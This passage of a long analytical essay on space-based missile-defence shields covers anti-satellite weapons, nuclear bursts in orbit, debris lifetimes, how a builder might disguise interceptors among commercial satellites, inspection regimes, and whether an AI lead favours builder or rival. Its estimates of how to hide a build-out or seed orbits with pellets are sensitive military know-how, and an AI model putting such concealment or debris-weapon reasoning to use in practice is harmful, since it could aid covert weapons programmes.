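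Speed also considered small defensive rockets, which would have to find a cold object the size of a bucket. If the attacking and defending weapons each worked 90% of the time, a satellite would have a 39% chance of surviving an attack by ten ASATs and a 6% chance of surviving an attack by 30.

Canavan (1991), by contrast, thought in *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* that with moderate shielding, manoeuvre and decoys, an attacker would have to spend 2 to 10 times as much as the defender to attack satellites carrying several interceptors. He thought the ratio would be 3 to 10 times better still for Brilliant Pebbles, which orbit singly. He reasoned that if satellites could use these methods to evade a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that kills from 10 km away, they should be able to evade one that has to come within a metre. He compared this to American pilots who survived missiles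 over Vietnam by jamming, dropping flares and turning hard.

Canavan and Speed were partly counting different costs. Canavan argued that if the satellites survive, only their defences should count as a cost, but if the attacker commits enough weapons to be sure of destroying them, the satellites should count too. Speed estimated the cost of the second kind of attack, which an attacker trying to open a gap in the constellation would have good reason to choose. Canavan's argument also depends on the satellites detecting the attack. "The trick is being alert," he wrote, but a satellite might get no warning of an ASAT launched from beyond its horizon.

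Canavan makes a good case, though, that decoys could do much to protect a shield against a sudden attack, provided they were still on board. An ASAT would have only a few minutes to tell decoys from satellites, and midcourse defences cannot reliably pick out warheads even in half an hour. Decoys would help less if only a small fraction of the interceptors were within reach. Speed calculated that if the fraction were 2%, decoys heavier than about 700 g would never pay for themselves.

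Replacing lost satellites helps against attrition but not against an attack through a gap, which would be over in minutes. The builder could also move neighbouring satellites to fill a hole, which in a peacetime campaign would force the attacker to destroy far more satellites. Speed estimated that if the United States accepted a thinner defence everywhere, the Soviet Union might have to shoot down half the constellation instead of a tenth.

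### What rivals already have

Thirteen countries are developing ways to attack satellites, according to the *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) from the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit group that promotes the peaceful use of space. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals. The foundation found that states in active conflicts use only non-destructive means against satellites.

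**Direct-ascent missiles** fly from the ground to the target without entering orbit. The United States, Russia, China and India have all used them to destroy their own satellites. Russia has tested a mobile system called Nudol about ten times with mixed success, according to The Space Review, and China may have a new interceptor. Hitting one cooperative satellite doesn't show that a country can hit 46 manoeuvring ones within minutes. But the number of missiles needed is modest for a large arms industry. Speed noted that the Soviet Union made over 140,000 surface-to-air missiles between 1977 and 1986.

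**Co-orbital weapons** enter orbit and approach their target. None of the recent close approaches between satellites was an attack, but they show the skills an attack would need. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) describes two Chinese satellites that docked and undocked in 2025, apparently to transfer fuel, and American satellites that flew close to three Chinese ones. France, Germany, India and Japan are interested in "bodyguard" satellites, which could protect a friendly satellite or attack a hostile one.

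A space mine is a co-orbital weapon that follows its target and explodes on command. Canavan rated mines as the main threat from space because they can be light and need little fuel once in place. But a mine has to reach orbit, and the main advantage of a direct-ascent missile is that it doesn't. Each mine also stays with one satellite, so 46 mines could open a gap over Hami only when their 46 targets happened to be passing together. To open one at any time, China would need a mine beside nearly every interceptor.

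**Lasers** on the ground can dazzle a satellite's sensors. In 2019 Russia's defence minister said at least five divisions of mobile missiles had received a laser called Peresvet, which is meant to hide their launchers from reconnaissance satellites. China has fixed laser sites and has probably developed a mobile system. Lair and colleagues think such lasers could be used against interceptors or launch-detection satellites. Burning through a satellite is harder. Canavan estimated it would take about 10 watts per square centimetre throughout a 100-second pass, which lasers could deliver only if engineers corrected for atmospheric blurring. He expected lasers to wear a constellation down gradually, since each attacks one satellite at a time.

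**Jamming and cyberattacks** target the links between satellites and commanders. Wright thinks local jamming could badly disrupt a shield whose interceptors depend on one another and on separate sensors. Brilliant Pebbles avoided some of this problem by having each interceptor find its own target. Russia and Iran already jam on a large scale, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). Samson and Brett also count 161 cyber operations against the space sector during the war in Ukraine up to March 2025. In January 2026 Iran sent false signals to Starlink terminals and briefly cut its population off from the internet. This is weak evidence about a shield, because a Starlink terminal is much easier to fool than a military satellite using narrow laser links.

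### A nuclear burst in orbit

Senior American officials have said that Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for low orbit. Russia denies it, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Such a weapon could be useful against a constellation with too many satellites to shoot down one by one, because a single detonation could disable many of them.

In space there is no air to carry a blast wave, so most of a nuclear bomb's energy leaves as X-rays, which weaken with the square of the distance. Speed estimated that at a distance of 11 km, a 200-kiloton warhead would destroy a satellite hardened against 10 calories per square centimetre. Neighbours in an evenly spread constellation of 5,000 are about 340 km apart, so the X-rays from one such bomb would destroy at most one hardened interceptor. They would destroy a satellite a thousand times more fragile within about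 350 km, and electrical pulses could damage unprotected electronics farther away. But because of the Earth's curve, only about one satellite in eight would be in direct view of a burst at an altitude of 500 km.

Radiation would damage the remaining satellites more slowly. The bomb's radioactive remains emit electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps. These electrons spread around the planet within hours and can remain for months or longer, irradiating every satellite that passes through them. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb called Starfish Prime at an altitude of 400 km. Several satellites failed over the following months, including Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion.

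The electrons that a nuclear explosion in space leaves trapped around Earth could ruin a constellation over weeks, but they would be much less useful for opening a gap at a chosen minute. Interceptors with enough shielding might survive for a long time, though shielding adds weight to every satellite. Commercial satellites would probably do worse, including those of Russia, China and countries outside the conflict, and the crews of both space stations would be in danger, but a government already fighting a nuclear war might not care. Russia or China could cause this damage by exploding an existing missile's warhead in space, without an orbital bomb.

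### Why altitude decides how long debris lasts

Destroying satellites also leaves fragments. A collision changes their speeds by different amounts, some by 100 metres per second or more. A fragment from a satellite at 400 km that gains 100 metres per second in its direction of travel will climb to about 750 km on the far side of the Earth, while one that loses the same amount will fall into the atmosphere within one orbit. The remaining fragments take different times to circle the Earth, so the cloud stretches into a ring within days. Over months or years their orbits drift apart, and the ring becomes a shell.

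Air resistance brings the fragments down. For a nearly circular orbit, the remaining lifetime is roughly

H ÷ (ρ × C × k × √(G × r)).

Here ρ is the density of the air, H is the height over which that density falls by a factor of 2.7, k is the fragment's area per kilogram, C is a drag coefficient of about 2.2, r is the distance from the Earth's centre, and G is the Earth's mass times the gravitational constant. Density changes most with altitude, dropping by a factor of about seven between 300 and 400 km and by about 250 between 400 and 800 km. The table uses average densities. Actual densities can change several-fold with the Sun's activity, and the lifetimes change with them.

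| Altitude | Light fragment (0.05 m² per kg) | Dense fragment (0.01 m² per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 5 days | 4 weeks |
| 400 km | 6 weeks | 7 months |
| 500 km | 8 months | 3 years |
| 600 km | 3 years | 16 years |
| 800 km | 40 years | 200 years |

Four tests on real satellites show the same pattern:

| Test | Altitude | Trackable pieces | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | About 860 km | Over 3,000 | Most still in orbit |
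| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | About 170 | All gone within two years |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | All gone in a little over three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | Over 1,500 | Most gone within about three years |

The American and Indian debris lasted longer than the first table suggests because the collisions threw some pieces into higher, elongated orbits. Those pieces still dipped into thicker air on every orbit, so they came down in a few years rather than a few decades.

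Anti-satellite tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 remain in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation. A year earlier, its *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* listed 6,851 pieces, with 2,920 in orbit. Allowing for the 53 pieces added to the catalogue, about 200 came down in a year, or 7% of those in orbit. The rest will tend to fall more slowly because they are higher up.

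### If a crowded shell lost control

A large constellation avoids collisions because its operators keep each satellite in its place. A cyberattack, a nuclear burst or a violent solar storm might end that control for thousands of satellites at once. A simple calculation, which treats the satellites like molecules of a gas, gives the average time before two of them collide:

t = 2V ÷ (N² × σ × v).

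V is the volume of the shell, N is the number of satellites, σ is the target area for a collision and v is their relative speed. Suppose the satellites are in a layer 20 km deep at 400 km, collide if their centres pass within 3 metres, and meet at 10 km per second. The first collision would come after about 38 days with 5,000 satellites and little more than a day with 27,319. Spreading them over a layer 100 km deep would make both times five times as long.

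The real interval would be longer at first, because satellites that had lost power would keep their orderly spacing until differences in drag mixed them up. An intact 715 kg interceptor at 400 km might take about nine months to come down, and in that time 27,319 of them could collide about 200 times. The collisions would be a disaster for other satellites at the same height, but they would directly remove less than 2% of the interceptors, so most of the damage to the shield would come from the loss of control.

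### Debris as a weapon

Ordinary wreckage would do little to deny the builder its orbits. Suppose that shooting down several dozen interceptors left 100,000 dangerous fragments in a layer 100 km deep. Each remaining satellite, with a target area of 5 square metres, would have about a 0.3% chance of being hit in a year. A constellation of 5,000 would lose about 14 satellites a year to fragments, compared with 1,000 to age. Proposed interceptors would orbit at 300 to 600 km, and most fragments at the lower end of that range would fall out of orbit within months.

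A state that deliberately made debris could do more damage. To match the losses from age, it would need to keep roughly 7 million centimetre-sized pellets in the same layer. They would weigh only about ten tonnes, but the state would have to replace them about every six weeks at 400 km and every few days at 300 km. A country with large rockets could do this. The pellets would also hit Starlink, crewed spacecraft and any of the attacker's own satellites that passed through the layer.

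Debris above 800 km would last for decades. Interceptors would not orbit that high, but some of the shield's sensors might, since the American military is putting its new low-orbit tracking satellites at about 1,000 km. China plans to put thousands of its own internet satellites slightly higher, so by attacking those sensors it would wreck a region it wants to use for the rest of the century.

Deliberately creating debris is therefore a poor threat for China in peacetime, and a somewhat better one for Russia, which has fewer satellites to lose. North Korea has almost no satellites. In February 2026 its ruling party named "special assets for attacking adversary satellites" among its goals, and Lair and colleagues would not be surprised if these included a nuclear-armed missile. Even for North Korea, though, debris would destroy interceptors too slowly and randomly to let a particular missile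 through. A state that could put pellets in orbit could use the same rockets to launch guided weapons instead.

### How soon each weapon could be ready

The table gives estimates of how long a capable rival such as Russia or China would need to seriously threaten a shield of 5,000 interceptors. These are judgements, because nobody has attacked a large constellation and the sizes of anti-satellite weapon stockpiles are secret.

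| Weapon | Present state | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming, dazzling and cyberattack | In use or deployed | Under 2 years | Effect on interceptors untested |
| Nuclear burst from an existing missile | Missiles and warheads in service | Months | Slow against hardened satellites, harms everyone |
| About 100 direct-ascent missiles | Tested, numbers unknown | 2 to 4 years | Decoys, and launchers that must survive |
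| Space mines beside most interceptors | Close approaches only | 4 to 8 years | Needs about as many launches as satellites it follows |
| Orbiting pellets | Not tested | 1 to 3 years | Harms everyone, must be renewed |

Direct-ascent missiles would be ready in time for a shield that took six or eleven years to build, and perhaps for one that took three. A rival could also build enough of them to keep up as the constellation grew. If the builder launched 4,000 interceptors a year, the rival would need about 80 more of these missiles a year to open the same three-minute gap. The rival could also attack the constellation while it was still small, though that would risk war.

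Opening a gap in the constellation is most useful to a state whose forces are intact. After a disarming strike that also targeted the ASAT launchers, radars and crews, these would have to survive along with the missiles they were clearing a path for. Mobile launchers would help, as would calculating the satellites' paths in advance, since these change little over a day or two unless the satellites manoeuvre. But ten surviving missiles and several dozen surviving ASATs would have to fire within minutes of one another, from different places, after an attack designed to cut their communications. The smaller shield, sized only to stop surviving missiles, is therefore less vulnerable to ASATs than its number of satellites suggests, as long as the strike on the ground has gone well.

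## Would rivals see the build-out and recognise it?

A rival can't respond to a shield until it knows that someone is building one. In the condition B < N + R, N is the time the rival takes to find out. N would be longer if the rival failed to see the satellites or mistook them for something else. Hiding thousands of satellites is close to impossible, but disguising their purpose might work for a while.

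### Tracking satellites

The United States, Russia and China all have infrared satellites that warn of missile attacks and detect space launches. Launch operators also warn ships and aircraft away from the places where rocket stages will fall.

Radars on the ground then track each satellite. A radar times the echo of each pulse to get the satellite's distance and measures the echo's shift in frequency to get its speed. Software fits an orbit to several readings, predicts the next pass, and corrects the orbit if the satellite arrives early or late. Telescopes also track satellites by their reflected sunlight. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, counts 16,946 satellites among the 44,964 catalogued objects in orbit. Radars routinely track debris about 10 cm across, so an interceptor satellite would be easy to track.

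The United States leaves the orbits of its secret satellites out of the public catalogue, but amateurs find many of them. Starshield, the military version of Starlink, has more than 200 satellites, most of them operated by the agency that runs American spy satellites, according to Live Science's *Secretive SpaceX satellites operated by US government are shooting disruptive radio signals*. Michigan Public's *A classified network of SpaceX satellites is emitting a mysterious signal* (2025) reports that an amateur, Scott Tilley, picked up transmissions in a band reserved for signals going up to satellites. He used other amateurs' telescope sightings to identify the source as Starshield satellites. Outsiders still don't know exactly how many Starshield satellites there are, but an error of a few dozen would matter little in a shield of 5,000.

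Tracking also gives clues about what a satellite is. The strength of its radar echo and its brightness indicate its size, and a sudden change of orbit shows that it has fired an engine. Analysts can estimate its mass from how fast it sinks. A 715 kg interceptor with 5 square metres facing forward would sink roughly 650 metres a day at 340 km if it coasted, according to the drag formula for debris lifetimes. A satellite of the same mass with four times the area would sink about 2.6 km a day. Radars can easily measure that difference, and comparing satellites at the same height removes most of the uncertainty about air density.

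Rivals would learn less from official paperwork. The 1975 Registration Convention requires states to give the United Nations each satellite's basic orbit and "general function", which a state could describe without mentioning a weapon. American companies also need a radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which publishes their frequencies, altitudes and deadlines. The American government's own satellites need no FCC licence, so government interceptors would not have to be disclosed this way.

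### Telling interceptors from other satellites

A satellite's bus is the body that supplies power, steering and communications to whatever it carries. Putting different payloads on one bus saves money, and it makes civilian and military satellites look alike from the ground. Starshield shares technology with Starlink. SpaceX also used the Starlink design to build four of the first missile-tracking satellites for the Space Development Agency, the Pentagon office that buys large numbers of low-orbit satellites. An interceptor's lifejacket could use parts of the same design.

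The largest potential hiding place for a build-out is Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of data centres in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved up to a million satellites, with the first due by 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The approval covers backup and emergency radio links, not the data centres themselves, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. Amazon doubts that SpaceX can meet the schedule.

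Interceptors would fit badly among these satellites. A Starmind satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). An interceptor at 500 km would have to descend 300 km to reach a missile burning out at 200 km, so a shield covering Hami from there would need about a fifth more satellites than one at 340 km. An interceptor at 500 km could not reach a missile that burned out at 130 km after 100 seconds.

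Orbits that follow the line between day and night also suit data centres, because the sun always shines on their panels there. Satellites in such an orbit would pass within reach of Hami for only about an hour near dawn and an hour near dusk. SpaceX has promised to release its satellites at a lower altitude and check that they work before they climb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). That would be an innocent explanation for a satellite near 340 km, but it would stop being plausible if the satellite did not climb.

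Starlink would be better cover. Lair and colleagues note that interceptors are usually proposed for altitudes similar to those of low Starlink satellites. One group of Starlink satellites also flies as far north as 43 degrees, just past Hami's northernmost silo at 42.45 degrees, so an interceptor in a similar orbit would be well placed without looking unusual.

The table lists signs that might give interceptors away.

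| Sign | What an observer might notice | How the builder could obscure it |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant mass | A heavy, compact satellite that sinks slowly | Add panels, or fire small thrusters |
| Orbital spacing | Even coverage of missile fields from about 300 km | Copy Starlink's orbits |
| Booster tests | A change of several km per second within half a minute | Test on the ground |
| Intercept tests | A collision or near miss with a burning rocket | Present the test as a ground-based defence |
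| Supply chains | Thousands of seekers and rocket motors a year | Attribute them to other missiles |
| Budgets | Money for production | Use secret budgets or vague labels |

Booster tests in orbit would be the hardest part of the build-out to explain. Wright's interceptor would gain 4 km per second in 27 seconds, while communications satellites take days or weeks to change orbit. If a tracking network detected a satellite accelerating that fast, there would be very few innocent explanations.

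One Chinese test suggests that weapon tests in orbit are hard to hide from rivals. In late October 2026, China tested a weapon designed to strike other objects in space, at an altitude of about 320 km. American officials confirmed the test roughly a month later, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. The test left no debris cloud that would have made it obvious to everyone. The public account doesn't show how quickly the Pentagon recognised the weapon or how well it understood it.

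Budgets and contracts can help a rival track the build-out, though they are unreliable. A rival knows which companies' factories and job advertisements to watch, and The Straits Times has published the confidential test timetable. But a rival that took the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for interceptors at face value would have overestimated the weapon, because the money was meant for a communications network.

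### How much warning a breakout would remove

A breakout is a move from a harmless-looking position to a working weapon that is too fast for others to respond to. The builder would have to convert the Starlink production line and launch interceptors in place of communications satellites. Converting satellites already in orbit would not work because their thrusters are too weak. Accelerating a 510 kg interceptor at 15 g takes about 75,000 newtons of thrust, while the electric thruster on a recent Starlink satellite produces about 0.17.

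If the builder launched interceptors in place of Starlink satellites, at the 2025 rate of about 3,000 a year, it could put up 5,000 in 20 months. Starlink customers might notice little at first, since only about 6% of the existing satellites are leaving orbit each year. Foreigners monitoring the satellites' radio signals would have a better chance of noticing, because the interceptors would not transmit to customers unless the builder also gave them Starlink's antennas.

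How much warning a rival gets depends mostly on whether it recognises the flight tests. The next table uses the middle estimate of a six-year build-out, with production interceptors first reaching orbit after four years. It assumes that the first flight test comes after a year and a half.

| First event that convinces the rival | Time after the decision | Warning before 5,000 are in orbit |
|---|---|---|
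| Public order or budget | At once | 6 years |
| First flight test | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| First interception of a test target | 3 years | 3 years |
| First production interceptors in orbit | 4 years | 2 years |
| Production interceptors, after six months of confusion | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |

A rival that missed the tests and mistook the first production interceptors for Starlink satellites would have about 1.5 years of warning instead of 4.5. With 4.5 years, it could probably field direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, though not a new fast-burn ICBM. With 1.5 years, it would have to rely mostly on jamming, stored warheads and nuclear weapons it could explode in space.

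A rival would have even less warning in the fast case, where the whole build-out takes three years. It would have 2.5 years if it recognised a first flight after six months, and 15 months if it waited for production interceptors.

The builder could also store finished interceptors on the ground and launch them all at the end. Falcon 9 would need about 15 months to launch 5,000 at its record pace. Starship would need about eight months if it flew fully loaded every week. The shield would be delayed by that long, because launching would start only when production ended. The builder would also have to keep thousands of fuelled satellites secret, and even one may be hard to hide. German media reported that NATO intelligence services knew of a single Russian satellite, built to carry a nuclear weapon, that had been stored near Moscow for years. NATO has not confirmed the report.

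A large commercial space industry would shorten the build-out even if nobody used it for deception. By the time a government decided to build a shield, the rockets, launch pads and satellite bus factories might already exist, leaving only the seekers and boosters to build and the tests to run. A rival could watch that capacity grow for years without knowing whether anyone meant to use it for weapons.

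### Harmless satellites and early responses

Uncertainty can also make a rival respond too soon. Russia told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" could become a legitimate target, and Chinese military analysts consider Starlink a military system, according to Huber. They have reasons for these views, since Ukraine used Starlink on the battlefield and the Pentagon later bought the service. If Starmind grew to 100,000 satellites, China might build more anti-satellite weapons even if the United States had dropped its plans for interceptors.

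A response that starts early can make N negative. If a rival begins three years before the builder decides to go ahead and needs five years to field its countermeasure, the countermeasure will be ready two years after the decision, while even the fastest shield would take three years.

Golden Dome's secrecy has not prevented such a response. Guetlein defends the secrecy as a way to deny rivals a head start, but admitted that it had also confused the American public (Tingley 2026, *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*). The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that Russia and China objected to the programme in a joint statement in May 2025, a little over three months after Trump's order. No interceptor existed at that point. Secrecy can still hide how many interceptors the United States intends to buy and how well they work, but without that information a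 cautious rival may prepare for a larger shield than the one being built.

In September 2026, Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" but did not describe them. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese arms-control specialist, responded that Washington had broken a taboo against conventional weapons in space, according to The Irish Times' *Weapons in space* (2026). Most outside experts thought Meink meant jammers. Meink also said that Golden Dome's interceptors were ready to fly, and Guetlein had called two tests phenomenally successful, according to Caras y Caretas' *Las armas de EEUU en el espacio preocupan a Rusia y China*. Neither official gave enough detail for a foreign observer to judge how far along the interceptors were.

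The reactions so far have been mostly verbal, and both governments had other reasons to criticise the United States. Governments on the US side also read ambiguous evidence pessimistically. In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China could put directed-energy weapons in orbit by the late 2020s. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported a Chinese military commentator's reply that Washington was using the supposed threat to justify its own weapons.

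### What the law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty bars nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. An orbital interceptor that destroys a missile by collision has therefore been legal for the United States since it left the ABM Treaty.

Russia and China want a new treaty against placing any weapon in orbit. The United States objects that nobody could verify it and that it would not deal properly with anti-satellite weapons on the ground, according to Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test*. In 2024 Britain joined the United States in blocking a similar Russian proposal at the United Nations, arguing that a weapon was too difficult to define. Weapons in orbit are indeed hard to define, because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. The objection about ground-based weapons is also fair, since such a treaty would restrict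 Golden Dome's interceptors but let Russia and China keep the missiles they could fire at satellites.

However, an interceptor is easier to define than most space weapons. A ban could cover any satellite carrying a separate vehicle that can gain several kilometres per second within a minute, a capability few peaceful satellites would need. Verifying the ban would still require inspecting the satellites.

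### Inspecting a constellation

Huber proposes a method for finding nuclear warheads hidden among Starlink satellites. Inspector satellites would fire a weak beam of high-energy photons at each target and look for the neutrons that uranium or plutonium would give off. In his simulation, 69 inspectors could check all 7,852 Starlink satellites in steady operation within five years, with a 90% chance of finding a single warhead. Seventeen could check a random tenth of them, with a 37% chance of finding at least one warhead if a state had hidden five.

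The beam would not find interceptors, which contain no nuclear material. But Huber's sampling argument works much better for them, because a useful shield needs so many. If f is the fraction of satellites inspected, κ the chance that one inspection recognises a weapon and D the number of weapons hidden, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − κf)^D.

Suppose a builder hides 1,000 interceptors among 10,000 satellites, and rivals recognise an interceptor 90% of the time when they inspect one. Inspecting 50 satellites at random would give them a 99% chance of finding at least one interceptor.

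Inspectors could use cameras in orbit, but checking satellites before launch would probably be simpler. With a scale and an X-ray machine, they could quickly distinguish a kill vehicle and its booster from an antenna. Cold War arms-control treaties already provided for random checks and permanent inspectors at important factories. Secrecy about spy satellites was a serious obstacle when states negotiated the Outer Space Treaty. In the year before the treaty opened for signature, 40% of orbital launch attempts carried a spy satellite, compared with about 5% today.

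Inspection in orbit would also need cooperation, since a satellite could move away. Huber's minimum terms include a yearly quota, advance notice, a promise that the inspected satellite will hold its orbit, and agreed rules for aborting an approach. States already fly close to one another's satellites without permission, and Russian "inspector" craft have followed American spy satellites. Such approaches could expose a few suspicious satellites, but they also look like the start of an attack.

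For a state that openly wants some interceptors, inspectors could verify a limit instead of a ban. If the United States wanted only enough to stop a small attack, it could declare a number and let other states check its launches against that number. Rivals would then recognise a breakout when launches exceeded the declared limit, and would not have to treat every new Starlink satellite as a possible weapon.

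## Does AI help the side that responds as much as the side that builds?

A rival that has recognised the build-out must still respond in time, and the builder may have better AI. Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could decide the contest through cost. His argument has four steps:

1. Missile defence has failed because it costs more than the missiles. In his illustration, another missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million.
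2. AI will be able to do most of the intellectual work in aerospace, such as design, systems integration and compliance paperwork.
3. That work makes up so much of the price that the leader's hardware could become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.
4. The rival lacks such AI, so its missiles cost as much as before.

If interceptors fell to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the leader would gain by building more interceptors. But interceptors start at $10 million in this illustration, so a tenfold saving would only match the cost of a missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving.

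### One missile, 250 interceptors

The illustration also compares one interceptor with one missile, but the builder needs about 250 interceptors in orbit for each missile at Hami. At $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $25 million for every $1 million missile.

However, no ICBM costs $1 million. If we guess that a Chinese missile and its silo cost $100 million, the builder would pay only a quarter as much as China. But the interceptors wear out after five years, and replacing them would make the two sides' spending about equal over 20 years. Pimpale's conclusion could still hold with the correct count, but only at his price of $100,000. The lowest published price, from Lair and colleagues, is about $4.3 million in orbit.

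If A is the number of interceptors needed per missile, p the price of an interceptor and m the price of a missile, the cost-exchange ratio is

A × p ÷ m.

The table shows how many times cheaper interceptors must become for this ratio to fall to one if missile prices stay the same. It assumes that a fast-burn missile costs 5% more than an ordinary one.

| Interceptor price today | Ordinary missile, first set | Ordinary missile, 20 years | Fast-burn missile, first set | Fast-burn missile, 20 years |
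|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.3 million (lowest published) | 11 times | 43 times | 48 times | 190 times |
| $22 million (CBO) | 55 times | 220 times | 250 times | 990 times |

A tenfold saving falls short in every case, although it comes close in the most favourable one. In a contest over full salvos, the builder would still fail the Nitze test, which requires that adding to a defence cost less than overcoming it.

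The claim that the rival's costs stay the same matters just as much, because if AI made both sides' hardware ten times cheaper, the cost ratio would not change. In his longer essay, Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of the large interceptors based in Alaska and California from $70 million to about $3 million each. Their silos cost about $21 million each, and he expects little saving there because most of the cost is manual labour and materials. An ICBM is a similar kind of rocket, so if China had the same AI and paid the same prices, a new missile and silo might cost $24 million without the warhead. The 250 interceptors would cost $25 million, so the two sides would spend about the same on the first set, but over 20 years the builder would spend about four times as much as China.

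### Stopping only the survivors

Pimpale's case is much stronger if the shield has to stop only what survives a disarming strike. After a strike that destroyed 95% of the silos, each new silo would require about 12 extra interceptors. At his price, those would cost $1.2 million, far less than the $100 million missile.

He makes this his main case in the longer essay, where he calls defence against an intact arsenal "probably still implausible" and sizes the shield for a few dozen missiles at most. He also allows very generously for interceptors that are out of reach. His 100,000 interceptors would stop ten missiles fired from one place. That is 10,000 interceptors per missile, 40 times the requirement at Hami.

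The survivor that worries him most is a submarine, which he says can fire about one missile a minute. That rate helps the defender more than he realises. Stopping 16 missiles launched at the same moment from the Barents Sea would take about 6,800 interceptors in orbit, with one shot at each missile. If the launches took 15 minutes, about 800 would be enough, because each interceptor is within reach for only about two minutes and new ones would keep arriving. But submarines can fire faster than that. In 1991 a Soviet submarine launched all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes. Stopping that salvo would take about 2,400 interceptors, or 4,900 with two shots at each missile.

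Even at CBO's price of $22 million each, 4,900 interceptors would cost about $110 billion, which the United States or China could afford without help from AI. A rich builder that wants only the small shield is therefore limited mainly by time. Pimpale accepts that a rival could use the three to five years of construction to add missiles, decoys and anti-satellite weapons. He still expects the builder to win, because better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next.

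### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

How much a rival's own AI would help it depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers whether a United States with a large AI lead could overcome each nuclear state's deterrent through disarming strikes, missile defences or gradual coercion. According to the essay, a disarming strike alone is unlikely to work, but a strike combined with a shield might.

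The essay concludes that the United States probably couldn't build a shield faster than China could respond. China has its own AI industry, so it could automate its factories and develop new weapons while the United States did the same. American leaders would then be too unsure that a first strike would succeed to order one, and China could use the delay to strengthen its forces. The cycle would continue until AI-driven innovation slowed. This reasoning holds if China can field each improvement before the United States finds a way around it.

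Russia has almost no AI industry, and the essay predicts that its economy and conventional forces will become obsolete unless a country such as China supplies it with chips and models. The United States might then outgrow Russia until Russia collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did, without ever having to stop Russian missiles. This would threaten Russia more slowly than a shield would. Against a shield built in the next ten years, Russia's best responses need little AI, since it has thousands of stored warheads and has already flown a missile that gives each warhead its own motor. Russia would struggle more if the contest went on for decades, because its economy is so much smaller than America's.

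According to the essay, the smaller nuclear states are the easiest to disarm, because they have few warheads and depend more on others. But Pimpale points out that Britain and France, as US allies, would be committed to respond if China attacked the United States, so China might have to neutralise several arsenals at once if it built the shield.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney makes the same distinction based on the gap between two countries' AI. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, he thinks China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. He also thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, because governments can keep their launch systems off outside networks and an attempt to disable an arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads intact.

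Delaney nonetheless estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. A government that expects this has reason to start work on new missiles before anyone decides to build a shield.

The deterrent at risk might also be American. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at or with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warn that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The three doubt that a production system this slow could keep up if AI sped up an adversary's science. They suggest preparing many different kinds of weapon, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, and using AI to find more. They think constant innovation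 could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, though at the risk of an arms race.

AI should help more with responses that are largely engineering and software, such as designing a fast-burn booster, an evasive flight path or a new decoy. It would save less time on making more copies of an existing missile, which involves little design, unless it also ran the factories. But making copies is already quick, whereas the side building the shield has to invent an interceptor that nobody has yet made to work.

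### How long is the lead?

Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. Leads in AI have been short partly because ideas spread between companies. OpenAI's o1 model reasoned through a problem at length before answering, and its rivals, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, soon had models that did the same. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies tried to copy its Claude models by training their own on Claude's answers.

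Some Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to run, which makes Pimpale's forecast for Russia look pessimistic. He expects Russia to rely on open models several years behind the best ones. If open models stay only months behind, Russia's main shortage would be the computers to run them. But the companies could stop publishing if their governments came to see the models as military assets.

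Suppose AI makes design work s times faster, and a rival gets equally good AI L months after the builder. If both start the same design on the same day, and it would take longer than L months without AI, the rival finishes later by

L × (1 − 1/s).

If the builder gets AI that makes design work ten times faster seven months before its rival does, a design that would take people three years takes the builder about four months and the rival about ten. That puts the rival just over six months behind. The delay never exceeds seven months, no matter how long the task is or how fast the AI works.

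The delay could grow to years if the lead grew. AI that speeds up AI research might widen the gap, and Pimpale expects governments to guard research secrets more closely once they matter for national security. A rival might also have good models but too few chips to run thousands of copies. Delaney thinks a shortage of computing power could keep China from competing even if it had the same models. Pimpale expects both China and the United States to make their own advanced chips by about 2030, which would ease the shortage, though China might still have fewer chips. Armed forces may also be slow to use what their engineers design.

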